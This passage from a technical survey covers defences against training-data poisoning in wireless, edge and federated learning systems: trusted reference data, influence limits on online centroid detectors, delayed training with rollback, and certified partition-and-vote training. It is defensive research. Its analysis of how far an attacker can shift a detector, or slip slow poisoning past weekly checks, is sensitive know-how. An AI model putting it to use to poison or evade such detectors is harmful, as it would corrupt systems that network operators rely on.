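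Trusted data help less when there is little poison. With 3% poison, the attacks by Koh and colleagues hardly moved the class averages, so a filter that knew the true averages would have done little better. The clearest example is the film-review data, where error reached 23% even though the filter had the true averages. Trusted data should help nearest-neighbour screening more, because without them poisoned points can evade it by clustering together.

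The reference set also has to be large enough. If each of *d* measurements has a standard deviation σ, an average based on *n* independent trusted records is typically off by

$$\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$$

With 600 records, this is 0.1σ for the six measurements in an Open RAN report but 0.65σ for the 256 numbers in a short radio recording. The operator also has to keep the set up to date, and someone must decide which newer records to trust.

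Operators can also use trusted records to judge a training sample by its effect on the model instead of its appearance. Nelson describes a spam-filter defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which excludes training messages that make the filter worse. Measuring that effect requires reliable test data. The method would probably struggle with poison that does harm only in large groups, since each sample would seem nearly harmless alone.

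Among the edge and radio experiments described earlier, those by Salmi and Bogucka and by Wei and colleagues used trusted reference data. The edge experiment showed the limit of this approach, because the false cluster could pass as a known service even though no attacker had altered the trusted history.

### Limiting what one source can do

A detector that keeps learning can also limit how much of its training data comes from any one source. Suppose it accepts records within a distance *r* of its current centre, then moves the centre a small step towards each accepted record. If the attacker supplies all the records, the centre can move as far as the attacker likes. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, the clean records keep pulling the centre back. The two pulls balance when the centre has moved by

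$$r\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

With 5% of the records, the attacker can hold the centre about 0.05*r* from its proper place. With 30%, the distance is 0.43*r*.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting the clean records. If the centre moves far enough that the detector rejects many of them, they pull it back less strongly and the limit no longer holds. The false-alarm rate therefore affects security as well as cost. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits for attackers who control only part of the traffic and for detectors with a bounded false-alarm rate. It concludes that poisoning works well without such constraints but can be made arbitrarily difficult with them.

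Defenses that limit influence have some of the best evidence in wireless systems, from Luo and colleagues' tests on spectrum sensing and Zheng and Li's work on limiting update size. But a limit on each source works only if an attacker cannot easily create more sources.

### Delaying and undoing training

An operator can keep new records out of training for a few weeks and save dated copies of the data and the model. If somebody discovers an attack during the delay, the operator can delete the affected records before the model trains on them. If they discover it later, the operator can restore the last model saved before the attack and retrain it without the poisoned records.

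The delay makes the model less up to date, and a rollback works only if the operator knows when the poisoning began, which is hard to establish when the poisoning is slow. At 5% a week, traffic on the affected route grows by about 16% in three weeks, but a comparison with the previous week never shows more than 5%. A comparison with a model from several months earlier would show the total increase, but on a network that changes as much as Abilene did, that total would also include a lot of ordinary growth.

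Among the federated experiments described earlier, the closest test is the one of FLDetector, which restarts after each removal. The experiments used images rather than wireless data and did not test a delay before training.

### Training with a guarantee

Certified training methods guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a particular prediction. One design splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on its part.

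Suppose 100 models vote on a radio signal, with 70 votes for QAM16 and 20 for 8PSK. If poisoned data changed 24 of the models, it could have moved at most 24 votes from 8PSK to QAM16, so QAM16 would still have won without the poison, by at least 46 to 44. If it changed 25, the vote without the poison could have been a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the signal carries a backdoor trigger.

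But an attacker may control far more than 24 samples. In a dataset of 10,000 recordings, an attacker with 3% of them has 300, enough to poison every model's training data. Each model also learns from only 100 recordings, which would probably make it less accurate.

Dividing the data by device would suit a wireless network better. The same vote would then tolerate 24 malicious devices, however many records each sent. With 100 base stations, though, each model would be trained on only one station's data, and a model trained on data from a quiet suburb might vote wrongly on data from a stadium. None of the wireless or edge experiments described so far tested this kind of voting, so they don't show how much accuracy it would lose on such data.
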